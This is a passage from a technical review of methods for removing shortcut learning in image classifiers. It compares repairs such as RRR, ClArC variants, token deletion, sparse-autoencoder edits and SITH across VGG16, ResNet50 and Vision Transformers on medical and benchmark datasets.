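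One experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers put a red patch in the corner of half the bird images, trained the last layer of a ResNet18 on the data, and then made the network forget the birds with patches. They also tested Fast Model Debiasing, which fine-tunes the network on copies of images with the patch masked out.

| Method | Accuracy on patched birds | Accuracy on test images | Time |
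|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 99.8% | 85.5% | |
| Retraining without patched birds | 14.1% | 75.7% | 210 s |
| Gradient ascent | 45.3% | 78.3% | 266 s |
| Low-rank fine-tuning | 48.7% | 79.0% | 198 s |
| Teacher-student forgetting | 45.3% | 84.7% | 323 s |
| Fast Model Debiasing | 74.7% | 80.4% | 296 s |

Aylapuram and colleagues count low accuracy on the patched birds as success. That makes sense for forgetting images but not for removing a shortcut, because a network that ignored the red patch would recognize a patched bird about as often as any other bird. A direct test would put the patch on cats and trucks and count how many the network classified as birds, but the paper doesn't report one.

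The band-aid example shows how forgetting can fail to make a network ignore band-aids. The head $2a_1 + 0.5a_2$ gives a benign picture with activations (1, 4) a score of 4. Gradient ascent on this picture changes each weight in proportion to its activation, so the lesion weight falls four times as fast as the band-aid weight. When the score reaches zero, the band-aid weight is still 1.76 and the lesion weight is −0.44. If the retained pictures hold the lesion weight at 0.5, the band-aid weight has to fall to −2 for the score to reach zero, and band-aids then count as evidence of cancer.

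The researchers similarly report that after gradient ascent the network found other cues connected with the red patch, so the shortcut persisted. Apart from retraining, low-rank fine-tuning improved their fairness measures the most, by 30%. It was also the only one of the four methods that took less time than retraining without the patched birds.

The paper's fairness measures can also give good scores to a network that no longer classifies accurately. On CelebA, where gender was a shortcut for recognizing smiles, gradient ascent reduced the gap in positive prediction rates between men and women by 97%, but test accuracy fell from 94.2% to 50.9%, about the level of guessing. The paper's combined score still ranked this method first.

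Retraining without the patched images discards half the bird images. Masking the patch keeps them but made the fairness measures worse in this experiment. Aylapuram and colleagues suggest that the absence of a patch had become a clue to the class. Avoiding this requires images with and without the patch in every class, as in the balanced sets DFR starts from.

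## The same shortcuts in VGG16, ResNet50 and a Vision Transformer

Most of the repairs so far have been tested only on convolutional networks, or on different networks with different data. In their study of medical classifiers, Pahde and colleagues applied four of them to VGG16, ResNet50 and ViT-B/16 with the same planted artifacts. Dreyer and colleagues had tested RR-ClArC on three convolutional networks, so Pahde's study also shows whether that method works on a transformer.

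The experiment used three datasets, each with an artifact in one class only:

- **Skin lesions (ISIC2019).** The networks sorted 25,331 images into eight types of lesion. The planted black circle appeared in 20% of the melanoma images.
- **Digestive tract (HyperKvasir).** The networks decided whether each of 10,662 images showed disease. A timestamp appeared in 10% of the disease images.
- **Chest X-rays (CheXpert).** The networks looked for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, in 28,878 X-rays. The researchers brightened 10% of the X-rays that showed it.

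All the networks started from weights trained on ImageNet. The researchers then trained them on 80% of the images and kept 10% for testing.

All three networks learned the shortcuts. On brightened X-rays, VGG16 wrongly detected an enlarged heart in 58% of the patients without one, ResNet50 in 73% and the Vision Transformer in 97%. On ordinary X-rays, the figures were 7%, 9% and 12%. The transformer also gave the most false alarms for the timestamp (70%, against 39% and 48% for the other two), while the black circle caused false alarms at about the same rate in all three. But the networks' accuracy on clean images was between 0.80 and 0.97, so each had also learned a valid strategy.

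### What each repair achieved

The table shows biased accuracy, with clean accuracy in parentheses. RRR used exact masks of the artifact, while the other three methods used a CAV. There are no RRR results for brightness, which has no location to mask.

| Artifact | Network | No correction | RRR | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | R-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | VGG16 | 0.25 (0.85) | 0.73 (0.82) | 0.64 (0.82) | 0.58 (0.42) | 0.59 (0.84) |
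| | ResNet50 | 0.28 (0.87) | 0.51 (0.84) | 0.76 (0.86) | 0.59 (0.82) | 0.60 (0.87) |
| | ViT-B/16 | 0.27 (0.81) | 0.59 (0.77) | 0.31 (0.81) | 0.30 (0.81) | 0.30 (0.81) |
| Timestamp | VGG16 | 0.67 (0.97) | 0.96 (0.97) | 0.95 (0.96) | 0.88 (0.78) | 0.89 (0.97) |
| | ResNet50 | 0.62 (0.97) | 0.82 (0.97) | 0.96 (0.97) | 0.92 (0.83) | 0.92 (0.97) |
| | ViT-B/16 | 0.42 (0.93) | 0.54 (0.92) | 0.42 (0.93) | 0.43 (0.93) | 0.42 (0.93) |
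| Brightness | VGG16 | 0.53 (0.83) | – | 0.82 (0.83) | 0.78 (0.77) | 0.78 (0.83) |
| | ResNet50 | 0.44 (0.81) | – | 0.79 (0.82) | 0.76 (0.72) | 0.76 (0.81) |
| | ViT-B/16 | 0.25 (0.80) | – | 0.31 (0.80) | 0.32 (0.80) | 0.32 (0.80) |

The networks started from different accuracies, so it helps to ask how much of the damage each repair undid. The damage is the gap between a network's clean and biased accuracy before the repair, and the share that a repair closes is

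$$\frac{\text{biased after} - \text{biased before}}{\text{clean before} - \text{biased before}}.$$

For the circle in VGG16, RRR closed (0.73 − 0.25)/(0.85 − 0.25), or 80%. The same calculation gives these shares for the other cases:

| Artifact | Network | RRR | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | R-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | VGG16 | 80% | 65% | 55% | 57% |
| | ResNet50 | 39% | 81% | 53% | 54% |
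| | ViT-B/16 | 59% | 7% | 6% | 6% |
| Timestamp | VGG16 | 97% | 93% | 70% | 73% |
| | ResNet50 | 57% | 97% | 86% | 86% |
| | ViT-B/16 | 24% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Brightness | VGG16 | – | 97% | 83% | 83% |
| | ResNet50 | – | 95% | 86% | 86% |
| | ViT-B/16 | – | 11% | 13% | 13% |

The methods that use a CAV closed more than half of the gap in every convolutional case and at most 13% in the transformer. RRR was the only method that helped the transformer much, but it lowered clean accuracy on skin lesions by 4 points. The ranking also differed between the two convolutional networks, with RRR the best method for the circle in VGG16 and the worst in ResNet50.

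Pahde and colleagues write in their abstract that they "successfully identify and mitigate these biases" in all three architectures, which is a fair summary for VGG16 and ResNet50 but too generous for the transformer. After the best repair, the transformer still misclassified 41% of skin images with a circle and 46% of digestive tract images with a timestamp, and no method raised its accuracy on brightened X-rays above 0.32. In the appendix, they more cautiously credit RRR with mitigating the transformer's biases "to some extent."

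The study gives one accuracy per network and method and doesn't report how much it varies across repeated training runs, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. The difference between the transformer and the other two networks is far too large to be due to chance.

Pahde and colleagues also ran RRR on the convolutional networks with masks computed from CAV heatmaps. In VGG16, thresholded heatmaps did almost as well as exact masks for the timestamp (0.95 against 0.96) and equally well for the circle (0.73 with either), even though the computed masks covered only the circle's border. Evidently, penalizing the part of the artifact that the network uses was enough. In ResNet50, biased accuracy was 5 to 8 points lower with computed masks than with exact ones.

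### Better accuracy with the artifact than without it

P-ClArC cut VGG16's accuracy on clean skin lesion images from 0.85 to 0.42. Pahde and colleagues attribute such losses to collateral damage. They say accuracy on biased images is low because an edit can't teach the network another strategy.

Collateral damage to valid features can't be the whole explanation, because the edited VGG16 did better on images with the circle (0.58) than on images without it (0.42). The projection gives both kinds of image the same component along the CAV. If that completely removed the circle's influence, the damage should lower accuracy on both about equally. Biased accuracy exceeded clean accuracy in five of the six convolutional cases, so this is probably not a fluke of one network.

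Perhaps the edit introduces an error, and what remains of the artifact partly cancels it. Suppose the projection lowers the correct class's score by 3 in every image, and the part of the artifact that the CAV missed adds 2 back. Images with the artifact then lose only 1 point, while clean images lose 3. This is a guess, since the study doesn't break the errors down by class.

R-ClArC left most clean images alone, which kept VGG16's clean accuracy at 0.84, with a biased accuracy of 0.59. P-ClArC doesn't always damage clean accuracy, either. In a one-dimensional ResNet for electrocardiograms with planted static, it reduced false alarms for the affected diagnosis from 43% to 2% of biased recordings, and clean accuracy stayed at 0.96.

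### Zero sensitivity and nearly as many errors

RR-ClArC reduced the transformer's average sensitivity along the CAV from 1.47 for the circle, 0.45 for the timestamp and 0.38 for brightness to 0.00 for all three. By that measure the shortcuts were gone, yet biased accuracy rose by only 4, 0 and 6 points, respectively. Pahde and colleagues report both results but don't explain the discrepancy. Several explanations are possible, though the published numbers are evidence against some of them.

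**The penalty was probably not too weak.** The researchers chose the penalty strength $\lambda$ on validation images. For RR-ClArC it was between $10^9$ and $5 \cdot 10^{12}$ in the convolutional networks but only 10 to 50 in the transformer. These values aren't comparable, because the right $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the activations and of the CAV. If the penalty and the test used the same CAV, a sensitivity of 1.47 gives a penalty of about 2.2, or 22 when multiplied by a $\lambda$ of 10. Guessing among eight classes gives a classification loss of only about 2.1. The penalty therefore dominated training at first, and it drove the sensitivity to zero as intended. On two of the three datasets, the chosen $\lambda$ was also the smallest one tried, as one would expect if no value made much difference.

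Detecting an artifact well evidently doesn't guarantee that it can be removed. CAVs in the transformer's last layer were good at finding images with added brightness or a timestamp. For the timestamp, they did better than CAVs at any layer tested in VGG16, but RR-ClArC closed 93% of the gap in VGG16 and none of it in the transformer.

The best explanation for these results is that the CAV didn't capture what the artifact does to the prediction. All three methods that use a CAV failed in the transformer, including the two that involve no training, while RRR, which doesn't use one, had some success. The projections, which remove the CAV direction, didn't help but also left the transformer's clean accuracy unchanged to two decimal places, so its decisions apparently depended little on differences along that direction. The initial sensitivity of 1.47 doesn't contradict this, because sensitivity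 is the effect of a step of fixed size. If inserting the circle moves the activations by only 0.1 along the CAV, the score changes by about 0.15.

The choice of layer could be responsible. For detection, Pahde and colleagues fitted the transformer's CAVs only at the last layer, where the activations are already close to the final classification. They don't name the layers used for the repairs, but suppose they used the last layer there too. Suppose also that one activation responds to the circle and another is 1 if anything in the picture, lesion or circle, indicates melanoma.

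| Image | Without circle | With circle | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Harmless mole | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The training data contain circles only on melanomas, so a CAV fitted within that class is (1, 0). A head that ignores the first activation and uses the second has zero sensitivity along this CAV, but it still classifies a harmless mole as a melanoma if someone adds a circle. At an earlier layer, before the network has combined the circle with the evidence from the lesion, adding a circle might change the activations in the same way for both images.

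A second possibility is that information about the artifact bypassed the repairs because of the layer they acted on. The study lists transformer neurons numbered as high as 371, so its "last linear layer" can't be the one that outputs two or eight class scores. In a standard ViT-B/16, the linear layer before that is inside the final block, which adds the layer's output to a copy of the block's input. If the repairs changed only that output, the copy could still carry information about the artifact.

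Redundant encoding could have the same effect. Attention weights depend on the image, so an artifact may change the class token differently in different images, and a CAV describes only the average change. There is no direct evidence for any of these three mechanisms. Because the artifacts were planted, testing the mechanisms would be straightforward. One could insert the artifact into images of every class and measure the change in activations at each block. The study reports no such measurement.

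### Where each network encodes the shortcut

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) compare the architectures more directly in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*. They trained five networks on Waterbirds and on the ISIC images with colored patches. The ISIC test set had no malignant images with patches, so they pasted patches beside malignant lesions. All five networks started from ImageNet weights and used the same training algorithm, learning rate and number of rounds. DeiT is a second Vision Transformer, and ResNeXt is a relative of ResNet. The table shows percent accuracy on the test set.

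| Network | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | ISIC, average | ISIC, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 83 | 46 | 84 | 37 |
| ResNet50 | 88 | 63 | 83 | 22 |
| ResNeXt | 89 | 70 | 86 | 42 |
| ViT-B/16 | 87 | 65 | 83 | 16 |
| DeiT | 88 | 66 | 83 | 12 |

The transformers did slightly better than ResNet50 on Waterbirds but worse than all three convolutional networks on skin lesions, though ResNet50's results there were closer to the transformers' than to ResNeXt's. Architecture alone therefore doesn't determine how much a network relies on a shortcut.

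To find out which neurons respond to the shortcut, Le and colleagues gave each neuron in the layer before the classification layer a *spurious score*. They used Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, to compute a heatmap of the regions that matter to neuron $i$ in image $j$, and kept only the strongest part, $b_{ij}$. With $m_j$ as the mask of the shortcut, the score is the share of the highlighted area inside the mask, averaged over $N = 50$ training images:

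$$s_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{\sum b_{ij} \odot m_j}{\sum b_{ij}}.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. If a neuron's heatmap highlights 100 pixels and 70 of them lie on the colored patch, that image contributes 0.7.

In ResNet18 on skin lesions, the scores ranged from 0 to 0.8. Neurons above 0.7 consistently responded to the patch and neurons below 0.2 to the lesion, while those in between responded to one or the other depending on the image. The researchers found no clear group of patch neurons in ViT-B/16, where the average score was 0.23, compared with 0.40 in ResNet18. They suggest that attention lets each neuron draw on the whole image, which spreads the shortcut over many neurons.

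However, the score is only a rough measure. Le and colleagues show a neuron that seems to respond to the edge of a patch but scores low because its heatmap barely overlaps with the patch. The Waterbirds results also fit poorly with the idea of spreading. An evenly spread heatmap would get a score equal to the share of the image that the mask covers, and the background usually takes up more of a Waterbirds image than the bird does. Yet the transformer's average score there was only 0.14. Perhaps Grad-CAM is less accurate at locating what neurons respond to in a transformer than in a convolutional network.

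### What happens when those neurons are switched off

Le and colleagues set the last-layer weights of ResNet18's high-scoring neurons to zero, which raised worst-group accuracy on skin lesions only from 37% to 40%. The small gain suggests that separate neurons don't encode the shortcut, since switching them off would then have removed it. When the team also refitted the last layer on a balanced set, accuracy reached 56%, compared with 51% for refitting alone.

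They then compared two stronger repairs, DFR and PruSC. DFR refits only the last layer, while PruSC, their own earlier method, freezes the trained weights and learns which ones to switch off throughout the network.

| Network | Repair | Worst group, ISIC | Average spurious score | Last-layer weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | None | 37% | 0.40 | – |
| | DFR | 71% | 0.39 | 80% |
| | PruSC | 73% | 0.18 | 65% |
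| ViT-B/16 | None | 16% | 0.23 | – |
| | DFR | 76% | 0.26 | 89% |

DFR and PruSC were about equally accurate on the worst group. PruSC mostly removed connections to the patch, while DFR removed neurons regardless of whether they responded to it and improved accuracy by recombining the rest. Le and colleagues conclude that refitting doesn't eliminate what the network has learned about the shortcut. That matters little if the goal is only to stop the network from using the shortcut, though a later change to the last layer could make the network rely on it again.

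The transformer's jump from 16% to 76% suggests that a transformer's last layer can contain enough valid information for a repair, and that refitting it on balanced images can work where RR-ClArC's use of a single direction failed. The comparison is loose because the datasets and artifacts differ. The paper also gives no average accuracy for the refitted transformer. In ResNet18 the average fell from 85% to 79%, so part of the gain may come from labeling more lesions malignant, as in the group's earlier DFR experiment with ResNet50.

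In another test on ResNet18, Le and colleagues trained an on-off switch for every weight on data that lacked one group, so that the network could discard weights useful only for that group. When they left out benign lesions with patches, the patch lost most of its influence. Accuracy on benign lesions was 93% with or without a patch. Accuracy on malignant lesions was 45% with a patch and 49% without, compared with 37% and 57% before. The 8-point drop on malignant lesions without a patch means that the discarded weights had carried valid information too.

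When the researchers instead left out benign lesions without patches, accuracy on those lesions dropped from 92% to 18%, while accuracy on benign lesions with patches stayed at 99%. The network could therefore recognize benign cases in two partly separate ways, by the lesion or by the patch.

Le and colleagues had no equivalent technique for transformers, so they looked at attention. In an example image, they chose a token on the lesion and recorded which other tokens it drew on. Most of the attention weight went to skin and lesion, but in one layer, 4 of the 12 attention heads (parallel units that each compute their own attention weights) focused on the colored patch. This shows how the two kinds of evidence can mix before the last layer, but establishing that those heads cause the errors would require switching them off. According to *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026),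 no earlier work known as of October 2026 had identified the mechanism behind a shortcut in a medical Vision Transformer.

### Whether transformers are more susceptible

Two groups of researchers have compared small networks on shortcuts planted in images and reached different conclusions. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) added a white square of 4 by 4 pixels, whose position always identified the class, to images from four standard datasets of digits, clothing and objects. They then measured how far accuracy fell on test images without the square. It fell most in Vision Transformers, less in networks made only of fully connected layers, and least in convolutional networks. Higher learning rates increased reliance on the square in all three types of network.

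A later version, *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)* (Suhail, Goel and Sethi, 2026), adds transformers without positional encodings, which represent each token's position in the picture. The paper is inconsistent about their results. According to the abstract, transformers without these encodings relied most on the shortcut, but according to the results and conclusion, transformers with them did, and those without were close to convolutional networks. The second account is more plausible, because a network without position information can't easily use the square's position.

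The shortcut in this experiment consists entirely of a position, which suits a network that receives explicit position information. The results also provide little evidence about band-aids, which can appear anywhere.

*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used texture as the shortcut and measured accuracy on images whose shape and texture indicated different classes. With simple shapes and a highly predictive texture, a small convolutional network classified 5.6% of these images correctly and a small Vision Transformer 3.8%. With handwritten digits, the attention-based network was much more robust. When the texture had always matched the digit in early training, it classified 48.0% correctly, compared with 3.2% for the convolutional network.

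In every kind of network, accuracy depended heavily on how reliably the texture predicted the label. Park and colleagues also froze several pretrained networks, including ResNet50 and ViT-B/16, and trained a new last layer on photographs with a texture laid over them. Averaged over the networks, accuracy on conflicting images was 56.9% when the texture was uninformative and 11.4% when it always matched the class.

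### Pretraining and training algorithm

The three networks in Pahde and colleagues' study differed in more than architecture. All were pretrained on ImageNet, but the starting weights for ResNet50 came from a different software library and were for a slightly modified version of the network. Pretraining can matter as much as architecture, as Kang and colleagues found when three versions of ViT-B/16 differed widely in how much they relied on an object's surroundings.

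The training algorithm also differed, because the researchers chose it by validation accuracy: Adam for ResNet50, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) for VGG16 and the transformer. SGD changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam also divides by the recent size of that gradient, so weights with small gradients change almost as fast as the others. Features that at first affect the loss only weakly are therefore more likely to be learned. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove for a small network on artificial data that gradient descent ends up using one of two informative features, while a simplified form of Adam uses both. In their experiments, Adam also gave higher worst group accuracy than SGD on Waterbirds and CelebA.

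Adam isn't always the safer choice. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) describes a test in which an added pixel served as a shortcut for classifying handwritten digits. When the pixel was faint, SGD did better than both Adam and Muon, a newer algorithm, because SGD's bias toward the dominant feature then favored the digit. When the pixel was bright, Muon did better than SGD.

In the medical study, training with Adam did not visibly protect ResNet50 from the shortcuts. Before the repairs, its biased accuracy was within a few points of VGG16's for the circle and lower for the timestamp and brightness. The training algorithm also can't explain why RR-ClArC worked in VGG16 and failed in the transformer, since both were trained with SGD. A low learning rate can't explain the result for the circle either, because the researchers fine-tuned the transformer at five times VGG16's rate.

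## Methods made for Vision Transformers

Repairs that use a CAV barely helped ViT-B/16, perhaps because a transformer spreads a shortcut over many neurons. Other researchers have designed repairs that target the transformer's own components, which provide several places to intervene.

### Where to intervene

The simplest option is to delete image tokens, as Kang and colleagues did to measure how much each one mattered. Deleting a token before the first block completely removes its patch of the image.

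Inside each block, attention heads move information between tokens, and a small fully connected network then processes each token separately. Both add their results to the token instead of replacing it. The final class token is therefore a sum over all $L$ blocks:

$$x_{\text{class}}^{(L)} = x_{\text{class}}^{(0)} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \big(\text{attention}_l + \text{fully connected}_l\big).$$

This running sum is the *residual stream*. An edit can remove a whole term, one head's share of a term, or a single direction. Later terms depend on earlier ones, so removing an early term also changes what the later blocks add.

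A head that responds to an artifact isn't always a good place to intervene. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* describes a head that places 34.6% of its attention on written annotations in 62% of chest X-rays. When the researchers painted over the annotations, the head's attention to the corner where they had been fell in 158 of 200 images. But switching the head off affected predictions no more on X-rays with annotations than on those without. The paper attributes this to several heads carrying the same information, though it is also possible that the diagnosis never depended on the annotations.

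### Deleting the tokens that show the shortcut

Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers*, find the affected tokens without group labels and delete them. They start with a fine-tuned ViT-B/16 and a set of held-out images:

1. Average each image's final tokens, leaving out the class token. Compress the average to 50 numbers and sort the images into two clusters.
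2. Take the 20 images nearest the center of each cluster and score their squares by how much they differ from the squares in the other cluster.
3. Keep the 200 highest-scoring squares of each cluster, the *prototypes*. A vision-language model captions them, and a language model condenses the captions into one sentence that names a possible shortcut.
4. Choose the cluster that contains the shortcut.
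5. Train a simple classifier to distinguish that cluster's prototypes from ordinary squares in the other cluster.
6. In every new image, delete the tokens that this classifier flags. The network has already added position information to the tokens, so the remaining ones keep their places.
7. Refit the last layer on images with the flagged tokens deleted.

The score in step 2 uses each token's *key*, a list of numbers that attention uses to compute how much weight the token gets. For a square $p$ with key $K(p)$, the score is its average distance from the squares $q$ in the other cluster:

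$$P(p) = \frac{1}{|C_{\text{other}}|} \sum_{q \in C_{\text{other}}} \lVert K(p) - K(q) \rVert.$$

Suppose the other cluster has one square of skin with key (0, 0) and one of lesion with key (0, 4). A band-aid with key (3, 0) is at distances 3 and 5 from these two squares, so it scores 4. Another square of skin with key (0, 0) is at distances 0 and 4, so it scores 2.

A person can make the choice in step 4, but the experiments used a formula. The formula favors a cluster if most of its images belong to one class and the network confidently classifies those images correctly and the others incorrectly.

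To test whether people could make this choice, Kuhn and colleagues showed 50 participants three of the one-sentence descriptions for each dataset, without pictures. The participants picked a description of the real shortcut 91.2% of the time, compared with 51.3% expected by chance. However, all the descriptions came from the cluster that the formula had already selected, so the study doesn't show whether people would reject false alarms from harmless clusters. The language model produced such false alarms because it was instructed to name a shortcut. For example, it named "the presence of skin" in photographs of skin.

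The researchers tested the repair on three tasks. Two had nearly the same shortcuts, in the same proportions, as the experiments with vision-language masks. These shortcuts were letters on knee X-rays, and band-aids beside half of the benign skin lesions but only 10 malignant ones. The third was to distinguish ImageNet's cartons from similar storage containers, with Chinese watermarks as a naturally occurring shortcut for cartons. The table shows percent accuracy averaged over three runs.

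| Method | Skin, worst group | Skin, average | Knee, worst group | Knee, average | Cartons, worst group | Cartons, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 51.7 | 86.2 | 37.3 | 76.5 | 69.0 | 91.2 |
| Equally large groups | 52.7 | 74.3 | 47.7 | 57.3 | 80.3 | 90.8 |
| Extra weight on errors | 66.3 | 82.7 | 40.0 | 78.1 | 72.0 | 91.9 |
| DFR | 59.3 | 87.7 | 41.7 | 77.8 | 80.3 | 93.5 |
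| Token deletion only | 61.0 | 87.3 | 80.0 | 80.7 | 75.0 | 93.1 |
| Token deletion and new last layer | 74.7 | 88.7 | 81.7 | 81.0 | 87.0 | 95.3 |

The full method gave the highest accuracy in every column. For the knee X-rays, deleting tokens alone gave almost the same accuracy. For the skin images, more than half of the gain came from refitting the last layer. The classifier deleted at least one token in every X-ray with a letter, but in only 89.6% of the skin images with a band-aid. Deleting one token may also leave most of a band-aid visible.

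Refitting could have created a new shortcut. About half of the benign images lose tokens but hardly any malignant ones do, so the new layer could have learned that missing tokens mean "benign." If it had, accuracy on malignant lesions with band-aids should have fallen after refitting, but it rose by 14 points.

The comparison with DFR is less informative than it looks. The held-out set was a tenth the size of the training set and had similar proportions, so it contained about one malignant image with a band-aid. If the researchers refitted DFR on that set, as its inventors recommend, they had almost no counterexamples. Token deletion has a clear advantage in that situation, but the results don't show how the two methods compare when counterexamples are plentiful.

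On CelebA, removing one shortcut led the network to rely on another. The prototypes showed clothing colors, jewelry and neckties, any of which can serve as a proxy for gender. Deletion also requires the shortcut to be confined to image patches that don't contain the evidence for the class.

### Switching off one feature in the residual stream

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) looks for the shortcut among directions in the residual stream. At each layer, the researchers train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites a token $x$ as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary:

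$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b.$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries of the list and sets the rest to zero. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat x$ as close to $x$ as possible. Each feature has its own direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Like a CAV, this direction can represent a concept, but finding it doesn't require labeled images.

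The next step is to find out which features contribute to a prediction. For a feature $u$ in one layer and a feature $d$ in the next, the method estimates the importance of the connection as

$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u'),$$

where $m$ is the class score minus the mean score of all classes, and $u'$ is the median value of $u$ over the dataset. Suppose a graffiti feature has a value of 3 in one picture and a median of 0. If each unit of it raises a "freight car" feature by 0.5, and each unit of that feature raises the class score by 2, the importance is 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3.

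The method picks the three most important features in the final layer, then the three features in the previous layer most strongly connected to them, and so on back to the first layer. The resulting diagram, called a *circuit*, is small enough for a person to read. For a photograph of a freight car, the circuit showed features for graffiti, containers and wheels feeding into a single freight car feature in the next layer. Graffiti is common on freight cars in ImageNet but isn't a defining feature of them.

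In this circuit, graffiti has its own feature at one layer, which feeds into a combined feature at the next. This kind of merger may be why the CAV repairs of ViT-B/16 failed, but one ImageNet example can't establish that the same happened with the medical images.

The researchers studied seven ImageNet classes with known shortcuts. For each class, they used the circuit of one image to identify the spurious feature, then switched that feature off. They used the test from SpuFix, which measures how well the class score separates real members of a class from images that show only the shortcut.

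| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original ViT-B/16 | 0.849 | 0.854 |
| One feature switched off | 0.848 | 0.904 |
| SpuFix | 0.848 | 0.917 |

The edit closed 34% of the gap to a perfect AUC using a single picture, while SpuFix closed 43% by analyzing all the training images of a class. The similar results suggest that the feature represents the same shortcut throughout the class.

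Overall accuracy is a weak check for harm to individual classes here. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so losing all accuracy on one class would lower the total by at most 0.001, the size of the drop in the table. Unlike SpuFix, the edit acts on a feature that all classes share, so accuracy could fall on a class that depends on the feature without visibly changing the total. The researchers also knew which shortcuts to expect, so the test shows that a person can recognize a known shortcut in a circuit, which is easier than discovering an unknown one.

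### Setting singular values to zero in CLIP

Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, edit the attention heads of CLIP, the network that matches pictures with text. Their method, Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads (SITH), examines the weights instead of the activations. After a head has determined how much weight each token gets, it multiplies the tokens by a matrix $W_{VO}$ and adds the result to the residual stream. Singular value decomposition splits this multiplication into separate parts:

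$$x\,W_{VO} = \sum_j \sigma_j\,(x \cdot u_j)\,v_j.$$

Each part multiplies the token's component along the direction $u_j$ by the singular value $\sigma_j$ and writes the result along the direction $v_j$. If a token's component along $u_j$ is 2 and $\sigma_j$ is 3, this part adds 6 units of $v_j$. Setting $\sigma_j$ to zero removes this part and leaves the rest of the head unchanged.

SITH can describe these directions in words because CLIP represents images and text in the same space. It approximates each $v_j$ as a weighted sum of phrases from a dictionary of 1.35 million concepts. Its algorithm selects phrases by balancing the accuracy of the approximation against how well the phrases fit together. For example, the phrases for one direction were "ocean beach," "surf culture" and the names of three places in California.

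Gentile and colleagues used SITH on Waterbirds, where the background is the shortcut. The last four layers of their CLIP model, a ViT-L/14, have 16 heads each and 64 directions per head, or 4,096 directions in total. GPT-5-mini rated from 1 to 5 how strongly the five phrases for each direction related to backgrounds or locations. The researchers set the singular value to zero for each direction rated 3 or higher. They then classified the birds by comparing each picture with text, without training on Waterbirds.

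| Edit | Overall accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Same number of random directions | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole heads that encode backgrounds | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Directions rated as background | 82.7% | 70.6% |

The random edit lowered accuracy, so the improvement comes from the choice of directions. Removing whole heads, an approach by Gandelsman and colleagues, gave most of the same improvement. Editing directions and removing heads can both affect many heads at once, which may explain why they worked even though switching off one head in the X-ray network had no measurable effect.

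The worst-group accuracy is still below the 74.9% that ResNet50 reached on Waterbirds before any repair, but ResNet50 was trained on Waterbirds and CLIP was not. The edit therefore corrected associations CLIP had learned from its general training on web images.

Gentile and colleagues call the method data-free. It needs no labels or training images from the task, but the step that aligns the directions with text uses the average representation of a large collection of images. A bigger obstacle is that most classifiers have no matching text encoder. One could decompose the heads of an ordinary ViT-B/16 in the same way, but would have to interpret the directions by other means.

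### Steering relevance toward named parts

*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) specifies which parts of a picture the network should use. GPT-4o-mini lists visual concepts for each class, such as "long beak" and "wings" for a bird. The segmentation system GroundedSAM outlines these concepts in the training images, and the method drops any concept found in fewer than 15% of a class's images. The remaining outlines form a mask $S$ for each image.

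Fine-tuning then adjusts the network so that its relevance map $\Phi$, computed with AttnLRP and scaled from 0 to 1, matches the mask. The loss has one term for squares inside the mask and one for the squares outside it, $\bar S$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}} = -\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{p \in S} \log \Phi_p, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} = -\frac{1}{|\bar S|}\sum_{p \in \bar S} \log(1 - \Phi_p).$$

A background square with a relevance of 0.9 contributes 2.3 to the second sum, while one with a relevance of 0.1 contributes only 0.1. The total loss is

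$$\mathcal{L} = 0.8\,\big(0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}} + 1.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}\big) + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}.$$

The last term rewards the network for keeping its own prediction, even when that prediction is wrong. Using the true label instead gave smaller gains on most of the shifted test sets.

Unlike RRR, which only penalizes reliance on the wrong pixels, this loss also rewards reliance on the right ones. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that ordinary classifiers get wrong, ViT-B's accuracy was 24.1% with or without the reward term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}$, but fell to 19.1% without the penalty term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$. Both terms helped on ImageNet-R, which consists of artworks and other renditions.

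Elisha and colleagues fine-tuned each network on only 1,500 images, three from each of 500 ImageNet classes. They tested on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, a set of sketches, and ObjectNet, which varies the background, pose and viewpoint of everyday objects. They included ConvNeXt-V2, a modern convolutional network, for comparison. The table shows percent accuracy.

| Test images | ViT-B before | ViT-B, RRR | ViT-B, concept-guided | ConvNeXt-V2 before | ConvNeXt-V2, RRR | ConvNeXt-V2, concept-guided |
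|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 80.4 | 80.9 | 81.4 | 86.5 | 86.7 | 87.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 13.3 | 18.5 | 27.8 | 16.3 | 20.9 | 27.9 |
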